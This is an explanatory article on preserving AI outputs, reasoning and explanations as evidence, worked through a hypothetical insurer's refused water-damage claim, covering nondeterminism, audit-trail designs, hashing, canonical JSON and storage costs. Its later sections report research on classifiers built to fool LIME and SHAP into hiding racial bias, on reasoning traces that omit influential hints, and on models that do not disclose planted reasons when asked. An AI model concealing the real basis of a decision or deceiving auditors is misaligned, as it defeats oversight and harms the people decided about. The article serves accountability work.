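# Preserving AI outputs and explanations as evidence: freezing, sampling and mirroring

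## Why an AI system's answer has to be kept, not asked for again

Preserving AI outputs as evidence means storing an AI system's answer, the reasons it gave and the circumstances in which it answered, so that other people can examine the answer later. This is needed wherever organisations use such systems to make decisions about people or advise them, as in insurance, banking and medicine. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the wider idea of an audit trail, a chronological record of events and decisions that shows who authorised what and makes later tampering detectable.

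A hypothetical insurer uses a large language model as its claims assistant. The model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. It makes 100,000 decisions a day. Each decision takes in about 2,000 tokens (the claim, the relevant policy clauses and the firm's instructions) and puts out about 500, roughly a page. On 10 March 2026, the assistant refuses a claim for water damage. The reason given in the letter is that the leak had gone on for weeks, whereas the policy covers only sudden damage. The claimant appeals on 10 November.

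A reviewer, who could be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a researcher or the claimant herself, now has to work out what happened in March. Having the insurer, which operates the system, run the claim through the assistant again may not show this, because what the insurer runs in November may have little in common with what it ran in March. The assistant has also made some 24.5 million other decisions in the meantime, and the model itself retains nothing of any of them.

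### What can change in eight months

The model that produced an answer may no longer be available. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. Each released set is a model version, and a model snapshot is one fixed version, kept or named so that someone can run it again. An insurer that rents its model can use it only until the developer retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists retirements of the company's Claude models, shows how soon that can happen. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were still available in March 2026, but Anthropic announced their retirement on 14 April and withdrew both on 15 June. It withdrew Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Requests to any of these models now fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available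 models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

Resellers set their own retirement dates. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.6 to leave its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September 2026, although Anthropic will serve the model until at least February 2027. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models and says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. The preserved weights will help in the November appeal only if Anthropic is willing to run the old model for it.

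The material supplied to the model with each request also changes, probably more often than the model itself. An operator places standing instructions (the system prompt), such as "refuse claims for gradual damage", before every request and adds the documents relevant to the case. The insurer may have reworded the instructions many times since March and issued a new edition of the policy. Instructions can also be lost when the service storing them shuts down. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, then set 30 November 2026 as the date for shutting that feature down. An operator that had recorded only a stored prompt's identifier would have to copy the text before then or lose it.

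An experiment at Reddit gives some idea of how much the wording of rules matters. O'Herlihy and Català (2026, *Escaping the Agreement Trap*) had a language model check 37,286 moderation decisions against one forum's rules, first with only the rule headings, then with short descriptions added, and then with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. The decisions and the model stayed the same. The model found that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases with headings alone and 7.4% with the full text. Removals, like an insurer's refusals, need a rule that authorises them, and for these the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. A reviewer who runs the March claim against a different edition of the policy is therefore not repeating the original assessment.

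Even if the model, the instructions and the documents have all survived, the same request can produce different words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, which engineers call token sampling. The temperature setting controls how far the pick may stray from the most likely token, and at zero the software should always take the most likely one. The seed is the number from which a random number generator starts, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Recording both the temperature and the seed does not guarantee that the answer will come out again word for word.

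Often it does not. The experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, put the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and obtained 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs went on to place his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". (The load on the server at the time slightly alters the arithmetic.)

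That difference would hurt nobody, but verdicts also change between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models as graders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, where one question out of 29 still reached 50%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refuses a request, and found it steadier. At temperature 0, a single run matched the verdict drawn from five seeds 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. These are older or smaller models doing other work, so the rates do not carry over to an insurer. Still, at 100,000 decisions a day, even 1.3% would be 1,300 decisions that a second run might reverse.

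Appeals presumably come from the doubtful cases more than from the easy ones, and there repetition is least reliable. O'Herlihy and Català ran 100 contested moderation cases through their checking model 1,000 times each, at a temperature of 0.1. In 44 of them the model found the decision indefensible under the rules in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. They had picked half the cases because these had flipped in an earlier test, so 44% is no estimate of how common the trouble is in ordinary traffic. (The paper also reports that the moderation decisions themselves never flipped. But the decisions were part of the input, so they could not have.)

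Even a recorded setting may mislead. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a trial of language models on a graduate economics exam, sent temperature zero with every request. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts that value without an error but ignores it. Two identical requests to the model on 17 June 2026 produced reasoning that differed in length by about 13%. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. An insurer that moved to that version could not resend a March request unchanged if it contained the setting.

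### Four things a reviewer may want to know

A reviewer of the refused claim may be after any of four things, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

The simplest question is what the assistant said. To answer it, the reviewer needs the exact text of the letter, its date, and some reason to believe that nobody has edited the stored copy since. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes a small program for keeping such records, calls this last property integrity. It separates integrity from provenance, the chain of documents, searches and model outputs that led to a conclusion, and a record can have either one without the other.

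A reviewer needs provenance to establish what produced the answer. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a case much like the insurer's, in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, the customer follows the advice, and months later the bank's underwriters find the product unsuitable for her. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version was serving customers that day, which prompt template and token-sampling settings were active, who had approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads. For agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions on a user's behalf, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should also log the tools an agent called, the plans it rejected and the influence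 of the documents it retrieved.

It is harder to establish whether the reason in the letter was the real one. Suppose the assistant refused the claim because of the claimant's postcode but gave a slow leak as the reason. The stored letter would look the same as if the leak had been the real reason. Ojewale and colleagues concede that audit trails show the order of events, not their causes. To find the causes, a reviewer has to experiment, for example by changing only the postcode and running the request again. This is possible only if the record is full enough to rebuild the request and the model is still available.

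Finally, a regulator may care less about this claimant than about how often the system errs. One record, however complete, is almost no evidence of that rate. The regulator needs many decisions, a fair way of choosing them, and an agreed standard of what counts as an error. The choice of standard can greatly change the measured accuracy. On a random sample of 26,902 moderation decisions, O'Herlihy and Català found that the moderating model scored 45.7% when measured by agreement with human moderators (on F1, a common accuracy measure) and 92.3% when measured by whether the written rules could support the decision. Another language model judged whether the rules supported each decision, so the second score calls for some caution, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

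### Why monitoring logs are seldom enough

The logs that operators often say they already have are weak evidence about a single refused claim, because engineers keep them to find faults and to watch speed and cost. For those purposes it is sensible to shorten long texts, keep one request in a hundred, and let staff correct or delete entries, but each of these practices can remove or alter the record of that claim.

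Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence from logs in four ways. Evidence has a fixed structure, whereas programmers choose the form of log entries. It covers every decision, not only those the code happened to report. Alterations to it can be detected. Finally, a reviewer who has only some of the records can still put bounds on what the system did, which requires, among other things, that a missing record be distinguishable from an action that never took place. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that an audit record needs rules for how long it is kept and who may read it, and someone accountable for it. The paper allows ordinary traces for low-risk operations, which seems right, though few claimants would consider a refusal low-risk.

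*Brain API* (2026), which presents a system for routing AI agents' requests under fixed policies, includes a small measurement of the gap. It compares the system's decision records with an admission log, the usual note of whether a checker accepted or rejected a request. The decision records contained answers to all six of the questions posed, and the log contained answers to two. The log didn't show which component had served the request or what the alternatives were, and it provided no way to derive the decision again. The system's designers wrote the questions, so its full score means little. The log's score is more informative because they gave it credit for the explanations that such checkers provide when they reject a request.

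### Freezing, sampling and mirroring

Freezing means storing the output and its explanation when the assistant gives them, so that later versions cannot replace them. In March, before the letter goes out, the insurer would write a decision record containing the input and context, the system prompt, the model version, the settings, the text, the reason and the time. In November the reviewer can read what the assistant said and see what went into it. Freezing preserves the reason the assistant gave but does not show whether it was the real one.

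Sampling here means keeping or reviewing a chosen part of all decisions, not token sampling. If the insurer picks one decision in a hundred at random and has people check those 1,000 a day, it can estimate how often the assistant errs, which no single frozen record can show. The sample usually can't show what happened to a particular claimant. If the insurer also *keeps* only one decision in a hundred, then on average 99 of every 100 people who appeal will have no record of their case.

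The insurer holds the frozen record, however, and is a party to the dispute. Two tools from cryptography help here. The first, a hash function, turns any data, from a word to a whole archive, into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a hash with no visible relation to the first. With the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can in practice compose a different text with the same hash, so a reviewer who has the March hash can check whether a letter produced in November is identical to the original. But the text cannot in practice be recovered from the hash. The software that Ojewale and colleagues built to record a model's live answers stores hashes of the request and the reply with, at most, a short preview, so the full text has to be kept somewhere else.

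A digital signature ties a record to its signer. The signer computes the signature from the record using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this record. Tallam would have the component that makes each decision sign the record immediately. This stops an outsider, or a clerk without the key, from substituting an altered version, but the insurer holds the key and could still sign a second version in November and date it March.

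Mirroring deals with that weakness. As the operator writes each record, it sends a copy, or only the hash, to a second holder. From the hash alone, the holder learns almost nothing about the claimant's leak, but if the insurer later changes the record, the two no longer match. Mirroring can therefore show whether the November record is the same as the March record, but not whether the March record was true. Nakrani states that his program assumes honest recording at the start. If the insurer's software records a tidier reason than the one in the letter, the second holder receives the tidier reason, and every later check will pass.

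## What the record of one decision holds and how much space it takes

Hashes, signatures and second copies protect only what the insurer recorded in March. If the insurer left out the system prompt, none of them can recover it in November. A full record for the refused water-damage claim has about ten parts, nearly all of them small.

### From the claim to the letter

The record starts with the input, exactly as it reached the model. This can differ from what the claimant typed, because the insurer's software turns her form into text and may shorten long answers. Suppose she wrote that the pipe burst on 2 March, but the software cut off her statement just before that sentence. A reviewer who has only the form will think the assistant ignored her evidence. With the exact text, the reviewer can see that the sentence never reached the model.

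A reviewer needs the system prompt to tell whether the model followed the insurer's rule or misapplied it. If the instructions in March read "treat any leak without a plumber's report as gradual", the fault lies with whoever wrote that line, and a better model would have refused the claim too.

The record also holds the documents that the search software fetched for the case, with the wording they had that day and in the order the model received them. Without these, a reader of the record can't tell whether the assistant misread the clause on sudden damage or the software supplied the clause from somebody else's policy.

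The record also has to name the model snapshot so that someone can repeat the run, and can connect the refusal with a fault that the developer later finds in one version but not the next.

Token-sampling settings and the seed take only a few bytes and are worth recording, even though they don't guarantee the same words on a second run. If a reviewer runs the claim 100 times and gets 30 approvals, the reviewer needs to know whether the insurer chose a temperature at which that much variation is expected. The record should also include the values of any settings the insurer left at the provider's default, since the provider may change the default.

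The record needs two entries for the output, because the text a person reads often differs from the text the model produced. Software may remove personal details, block certain phrases or insert the answer into a standard letter. Suppose the model wrote "refuse, unless the claimant can show that the pipe burst suddenly", but the letter template had room only for the refusal. An insurer that kept only the model's text would have no record of what the claimant read and relied on, while a reviewer who had only the letter would blame the model for omitting the condition.

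Many assistants also call tools, which are other programs that look things up or carry out actions. The claims assistant might query a database of plumbers' reports and later close the file. For each call, the record needs both the request and the response. If the database timed out and returned nothing, the assistant may have concluded that no report existed, and a record of the request alone would not reveal the mistake.

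If an employee approved the refusal, the record should show who it was, when they approved it, and what was on the screen. Otherwise the insurer can say that a person made the decision, and nobody can check. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for recording the actions of AI agents, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) recommend that the approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the particular action, because anyone who can write to the log can type a name into it. The approval time is also useful, because an employee who approved a page-long refusal three seconds after it appeared probably did not read it.

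Finally, every part needs a timestamp so that the decision can be matched to events around it, such as a change of instructions that morning or a new edition of the policy at midnight. The timestamp comes from the insurer's own clock, so by itself it is only the insurer's claim.

### Why a link or the name "latest" freezes nothing

A link saves space but doesn't preserve the document it points to. It takes a hundred bytes where the document might take a hundred thousand, and for most purposes engineers are right to prefer storing links. But whoever controls the linked location can put something else there. If the March record links to the insurer's home policy, a reviewer who follows the link in November will read the November edition and may never notice.

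The name "latest" has the same defect. Software often accepts this name in place of a version number, and the provider (or the insurer's own engineers) can point it to each new release. A record with "latest" in the model field therefore refers to a different model every few months. Similarly, a record that identifies the prompt only as "claims-current" refers to different text whenever the prompt is revised.

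A dated version name is much better, but it still depends on the provider not changing the model under that name. An insurer that runs a model on its own machines can avoid this dependence by computing a hash of the weights file. An insurer that rents a model never sees the weights, so it has to trust the provider.

A record can identify a document by its hash. The recording program that Nakrani describes attaches to each decision the hash of every passage the search software retrieved. This identifies the exact text that went into the decision without copying confidential material into the log. But someone must still keep the text, because an insurer that has thrown away the March edition of a document cannot recover it from the hash. The safe arrangement is to keep the document in a store where staff cannot delete it unnoticed, and to put its hash in the record. Ojewale and colleagues propose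 that the hashes in their audit trail point to fuller logs under stricter access rules, which works as long as those logs exist.

### Two published designs

The Agent Flight Recorder, which appeared in September 2026, records an agent's work one action at a time. Its designers regard a wrong sequence of actions, rather than a wrong answer, as the main way in which long-running agents fail, and they chose the contents of each event accordingly. Every event has eight fields:

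1. Intent: the action the model proposed, as a tool name and its arguments. For the insurer this could be "send letter", with the text of the refusal as the argument.
2. Policy evaluation: which automatic checks examined the proposal, whether each one allowed it, denied it or passed it up to a person, and which version of the checking rules applied.
3. Human approval: who approved, what prompt they saw, and when.
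4. Execution: the command that actually ran, with its exact parameters.
5. Effects: what changed or came back, including errors. The field holds the observable result and not the agent's account of it.
6. Context provenance: the sources retrieved, with their hashes, the earlier tool results the agent drew on, and whether it was working in a test system or the live one.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent's program, its tools and any add-on packages.
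8. Delegation provenance: which other agent asked for the action, the hash of that request in the other agent's own log, and how much authority came with it. This would matter if a broker's agent had submitted the claim.

Separating intent from execution is useful for the letter. If the first field contains the condition about a sudden burst and the fourth does not, something between the model and the post room removed it. The design deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning text.

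Bindschaedler and colleagues also split each event in two. The full contents, or payload, go into separate storage, where the operator can encrypt them. The log holds a small record of fixed size, with an event number, the time, the tool's name, the recorder's identity, a hash of the payload and a hash of the previous record. The insurer could show a reviewer the whole sequence of small records without exposing any claimant's details, then open the payload of the one claim in dispute. However, if the payload store fails and nobody has a copy, the small record proves only that the payload existed.

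The eight fields don't include the system prompt, the model version or the token-sampling settings. The hash of the agent's program would cover a prompt written into the code, but not the weights of a rented model. These omissions are understandable because the format was designed for disputes such as who deleted a database and who allowed it. An insurer that adopted it for refusal letters would have to add those three items and the claimant's own input before anyone could rerun a refusal.

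The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues, from January 2026, is much broader. It records events throughout a model's life: dataset registration, training, testing, release, changes of settings and incidents. Every event has the same short set of fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, two hashes that link it to the previous event, and an optional signature.

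People's decisions go into the same log as these technical events. An approval authorises a step such as releasing a model. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a formal statement, such as that testing was complete. Each entry includes its owner, the reason and any limits. Suppose the insurer's risk committee had approved the assistant in February only for claims below €2,000, and the water damage came to €9,000. The refusal would then be outside the assistant's approved use, but nobody could tell that from the record of the refusal alone. The design also lets an industry add its own rules, such as requiring an approval in the log before any release, and a program can then search for releases without one.

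The trail stores prompt templates and token-sampling settings when somebody changes them, not with every answer. To learn what applied on 10 March, a reviewer looks for the last change before that date. This saves space but can go wrong in two ways. If an engineer changed the instructions without producing an event, the reviewer will read the wrong ones without realizing it. And if the insurer was testing new instructions on a tenth of its customers, the reviewer can't tell from the date alone which version this claimant got. The deployment identifier helps with the second problem if every decision record includes it. A simple remedy for both would be to put a hash of the complete configuration into each decision record. At 32 bytes a hash, 100,000 decisions a day would add 3.2 MB, and an unrecorded change would produce a hash that matches no known configuration.

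The two designs complement each other fairly well. The flight recorder's events cover what happened to one claim, and the audit trail covers who had put the assistant in a position to decide it. Neither was built around the letter a claimant receives, so the insurer would still need its own list.

### Giving the same content the same bytes

Before it can compute a hash of a record, the insurer's software has to turn the record into a series of bytes, which programmers call serialisation. Here an awkward problem arises, because one record can have many equally correct serialisations. A common format for such data is JSON, which writes information as pairs of names and values. These two lines describe the same payment:

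`{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 4.50}`

`{"amount":4.5,"currency":"EUR"}`

Any program that reads JSON will treat the two forms of the record as equal, but their bytes differ, so their hashes won't match. If the insurer wrote the record in the first form in March and a new database returns it in the second form in November, the check will fail even though nobody has altered the record. After a few false alarms like that, the insurer could easily dismiss a real alteration as another one.

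Canonical serialisation solves this by allowing only one form. *RFC 8785*, a technical specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out the rules for JSON. Software that follows them removes the spaces between items, sorts the names, writes each number in one prescribed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual scheme for turning characters into bytes. Both lines above then become the second one. Lists keep their order because it may carry meaning. No object in a record may use the same name twice.

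The rules treat every number as a double-precision value, a standard computer format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. In the specification's example, 2 to the power of 68 becomes 295147905179352830000, with its last digits rounded. An insurer's 20-digit claim number could change in the same way. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such values as text.

Accented letters also matter, because Unicode, the standard list of characters, allows "é" to be stored as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on the page but produce different bytes (C3 A9 and 65 CC 81). The specification does not convert between them and requires every program that handles the text to leave it unchanged. That seems right for evidence, since a record of what the model wrote should not contain corrections. But if a database converts one form to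 the other, or trims a space from the end of the text, the hash will no longer match.

The flight recorder uses deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for the order of names and the encoding of numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that this also removes JSON's trouble with Unicode, but Unicode can encode "é" in two ways, and rules about names and numbers would not convert one into the other. Another solution is to wrap the original bytes in a plain encoding and hash those, as some signature systems do. The advantage of putting the JSON into a canonical form instead is that the record remains ordinary JSON, which people and programs can read and search.

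### The space, on stated assumptions

The figures below are calculated rather than measured. They assume 4 bytes of text per token, which is roughly right for English, and the insurer's 100,000 decisions a day at 2,500 tokens each. The storage prices come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, which lists hourly rates. At 730 hours a month, ordinary ("Standard") storage in a single region costs about $0.020 per gibibyte a month, and archive storage, meant for data that people seldom read, costs about $0.0012. A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. Rates vary by location.

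| What the insurer keeps | Per decision | Per day | After one year | Monthly price of that year's data, Standard | The same, Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of input and output | 10 kB | 1 GB | 365 GB | $6.80 | $0.41 |
| Top 20 token probabilities | 80 kB | 8 GB | 2.9 TB | $54 | $3.30 |
| Full internal activations | 3.3 GB | 328 TB | 120 PB | $2.2 million | $134,000 |
| One snapshot of a 70-billion-parameter model | none | none | 140 GB, once | $2.60 | $0.16 |

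So the text of 36.5 million decisions would fit on a laptop. The small log records add little. Bindschaedler and colleagues report 512 bytes per event for their complete system, so one event per decision comes to about 51 MB a day. For text of this length, the price of disk space is hardly a reason not to keep every conversation, though an operator may have other good reasons, above all privacy.

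Token probabilities show how close the model came to writing something else. At each of the 500 steps that produce the letter, the software can save the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities, using 4 bytes for each token's number and 4 for its probability, for a total of 20 × 500 × 8 = 80,000 bytes. A reviewer could then see whether the word "gradual" had a probability of 98% or was only slightly more likely than "sudden". This is eight times as much data as the text, but it still costs little to store, and a later run might not produce the same figures.

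Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. If a model has 80 layers and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, at 16 bits (2 bytes) a number, storing them takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, per token. A decision of 2,500 tokens therefore takes 3.3 GB, and this leaves out much of what is computed inside each layer. If the model has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, it takes up 140 GB, about as much as the activations from 43 such decisions.

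It therefore makes more sense to keep one copy of the model and recompute the activations only for the few decisions that someone disputes. This requires the snapshot and the exact input, and the results will match the originals except for small differences in the arithmetic. The insurer can do this only if it has the weights. Compressed fingerprints of activations also take far less space than the full activations.

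### Storing each document once

Much of the insurer's 10 kB is repetition, since the same instructions accompany every claim and the same few hundred clauses recur. The software can store each of these texts once, under its hash, and put only the hash in the decision record. It skips any text whose hash is already in the store.

If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are standard text in five pieces, each claim has 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens of its own, which take 4 kB. The five hashes add 160 bytes. The record shrinks from 10 kB to about 4.2 kB, and a day's records from 1 GB to 0.42 GB. Once a year of records has accumulated, this saves the insurer about $4 a month on ordinary storage, which is too little to justify the staff time.

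The method becomes worthwhile when the documents are long. The assistant saw only the clauses that the search software picked, but a reviewer may want the whole policy, in case the search missed an exception that would have helped the claimant. If the policy runs to 100 kB, storing a separate copy for every decision would take 10 GB a day. One shared copy takes 100 kB, and the hashes that refer to it add 3.2 MB a day, so the insurer can keep the complete edition used for each refusal.

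If records share one stored copy of the March instructions and somebody deletes it, every record from that period loses them, so the store must keep a text for as long as any record refers to it. The software also has to record the order of the pieces and any text between them, or nobody can reconstruct the exact input. Sharing saves space only while the pieces stay the same. If the search software starts splitting the policy at different points, every passage gets a new hash and the store fills up with near-duplicates.

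### Charges for small files

Google Cloud charges for each write as well as for each gigabyte stored. A thousand writes cost $0.005 in Standard storage and $0.05 in Archive. If the insurer wrote every record as a separate file, 100,000 writes a day would cost $0.50 in Standard and $5 in Archive. The Archive writes would come to about $150 a month, while holding a full year of records there would cost 41 cents a month.

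Amazon's archives are also a poor fit for small files. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* price page, Glacier Flexible Retrieval and Glacier Deep Archive add 40 KB of billed metadata to every object, so the insurer's 10 kB record is charged as about 50 kB. Glacier Instant Retrieval and two classes for infrequently read data bill any object under 128 KB as if it were 128 KB, nearly thirteen times the record's actual size.

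The remedy is to write each record to ordinary storage at once, and later to pack about a thousand into one archive file. A day's records then need 100 archive writes, which cost half a cent in total at Google's rate. Each record inside the file keeps its own hash, so packing does not weaken the evidence. Google charges $0.05 per gibibyte to read from Archive, plus any charge for sending the data elsewhere. Without that extra charge, reading the 10 MB file that contains the March refusal costs well under a cent, and reading the whole year's text costs about $17.

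Packed files are awkward to change, though. Google bills anything in Archive for at least 365 days and treats rewriting a file as deleting it and storing a new one. AWS has minimums of 90 or 180 days, depending on the archive class. If the insurer had to remove one claimant's record before the minimum term ended, it would have to rewrite a file that also holds 999 other people's records, and pay for the old version until the term ran out. That charge would be trivial. It would be harder to rebuild the file without damaging the other records and to show afterwards that only one record had been removed.

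## Keeping the explanation that was given

The record of the refusal should keep the explanation as well as the answer, but "explanation" can mean four things. The claimant read a reason in her letter. A scoring program may have produced feature attributions, numbers that show how much each fact about the claim counted. The language model may have written a reasoning trace, a chain of reasoning produced before the answer. If someone asks the assistant in November why it refused the claim, it will produce an account that did not exist in March.

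Freezing the March explanations doesn't make them faithful, which is the researchers' word for an explanation that names what actually produced the answer.

### The reason in the letter

The letter is the easiest of these to keep, because a full record already contains the text the claimant read. Keeping only a reason code such as "G4" would not be enough, since somebody may later reword the table that translates G4 as "the leak had gone on for weeks".

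The ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, advises organisations to document the actual explanation of an outcome as well as the process behind the system. It also advises them to track how each model version differs from the last, so they can explain why a particular version decided as it did. A reviewer can compare the stored explanation with the policy and the claimant's evidence.

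### How LIME and SHAP divide up a score

Suppose the insurer also runs a small conventional model that scores each claim for signs of gradual damage, and the assistant sees the score. The score depends on facts such as the age of the pipe and how long the customer took to report the leak. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for estimating how much each fact contributed. Both work by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes, without examining the model's internals.

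LIME makes a few hundred or a few thousand altered copies of the claim and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the real claim. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is a player's fair share of what a team has won. SHAP adds a claim's facts one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over different orders to get each fact's contribution. Most models cannot run with a fact missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other claims, called background data. The contributions add up to the difference between this claim's score and the average score of the background data.

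According to *The best way to select features?* (2020), LIME and SHAP results can vary by chance because LIME makes random alterations and SHAP takes the features in random orders. (A version of SHAP for models built from decision trees has no such randomness, and gives the same result every time for a fixed model.) *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a test that ran SHAP five times per case on a neural network with many input features, changing only the random choices. In 54.8% of cases the leading feature was not the same in all five runs, and any two runs gave different leading features 37.9% of the time. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that a larger background dataset gave steadier SHAP values and rankings, and suggests using the whole training set if possible.

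A reviewer can check an attribution only if the insurer keeps its numbers, the scoring model, the claim as that model received it, the attribution software with its version and settings, the background data and the random seed. This takes little space. A background of 100 claims with 20 facts each, at 8 bytes a number, takes up 16 kB, and the insurer can store it once under its hash for as long as it stays in use. The background claims belong to other customers, but using averages of groups of similar claims would keep most of their details out of the evidence.

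### One claim, two main factors

This example shows what happens without the old background data. Suppose the score is twice the reporting delay in days plus the pipe's age in years, and the insurer treats any leak scoring above 60 as gradual. The claimant reported the leak after 20 days and her pipe was 30 years old, so her score is 40 + 30 = 70.

For a model this simple, SHAP needs no random sampling. Each fact contributes its weight times the difference between the claimant's value and the background average. In March the background came from winter claims. By November the insurer has replaced it with claims from August, when many customers came home from holiday to find weeks-old leaks.

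| | March background | November background |
|---|---|---|
| Average reporting delay | 5 days | 18 days |
| Average age of pipe | 20 years | 20 years |
| Average score | 30 | 56 |
| Contribution of the delay | 2 × (20 − 5) = 30 | 2 × (20 − 18) = 4 |
| Contribution of the pipe's age | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Sum of contributions | 70 − 30 = 40 | 70 − 56 = 14 |

In March the main factor was the delay, and in November it is the age of the pipe, though the model, the claim and the score are the same and nobody has made a mistake. The main factor changed because the March figures compare the claimant with people who mostly reported within a week, while the November figures compare her with holidaymakers, among whom a 20-day delay is ordinary. An insurer that had kept only the software could tell the court in good faith that the old pipe mattered most, and the claimant could reasonably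 reply that the company had changed its story.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports a similar result. When the background was all zeros, each feature's contribution exactly equaled its value. The contributions for the same model were drastically different when the background was 100 random points between 0 and 10. The zeros gave a tidier explanation, but choosing them required knowing how the model worked, which users often don't.

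### Attributions built to mislead

An operator can also design a system so that its attributions are wrong, even if they are perfectly preserved. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP test often look unlike real cases, so a program can learn to tell the two apart. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with classifiers that apply a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to anything that looks like an altered copy.

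One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule labelled people as high risk purely by race, and the harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place in 84% of cases, or 67% when the harmless rule used two invented features. On real defendants, the classifier built to deceive LIME agreed with the biased rule every time, and the one built to deceive SHAP agreed with it 91% of the time.

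The attack depends on how accurately the program detects altered copies. LIME failed only when detection was fairly accurate (an F1 score of about 0.8), but then it failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at a much lower score, about 0.45, and got worse gradually as detection improved. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

Storing the seed and background would not expose this trick, because a rerun would give the same innocent-looking result. A reviewer would do better to examine the classifier's decisions on real cases, since the bias has to show up there to have any effect. The reviewer would need many decision records, chosen by someone other than the operator.

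### What a reasoning trace leaves out

Many current language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. To check a trace later, a reviewer needs its full text, the model version and settings, and the input that led to it. The way these models are trained gives little reason to treat the trace as a record of how they reached the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers in the right format, and that the content of the traces did not directly affect the reward.

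Researchers often test traces by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The 41,832 runs come to seven per question for each model, presumably one without a hint and one with each type.

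When a hint had changed the answer, the traces acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model, Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9% for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests that Young cites found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The best newer result is much better, although the tests may not be strictly comparable. Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with people. An insurer's files probably contain plenty of these, such as a claims handler's note that reads "looks like an old leak to me".

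*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that a reasoning trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer right, and that models often keep producing reasoning long after the answer is settled. A dispute over one clause and one date may not need much reasoning, so the trace of the water-damage refusal could be less reliable. If the trace mentions the claimant's postcode, the reviewer can test whether the postcode affected the refusal. A trace that doesn't mention it is only weak evidence that the postcode played no part.

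### Asking the model afterwards

An account produced in November has a further weakness, because the model retains nothing of the March decision. It can only write an explanation that fits the material the insurer gives it. The insurer should therefore date the account and store it with the exact question, the model version, and all the material the model was given.

Even immediately after an answer, such accounts are poor evidence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's own trace telling it to leave Einstein out. The reason given was either mild (pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name)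 or hatred of humans. They then asked the model why its list did not mention him. They used 50 such questions and ran each one 100 times per model and condition.

| Model | Still named the item: mild / hostile reason | Later disclosed the planted reason: mild / hostile |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

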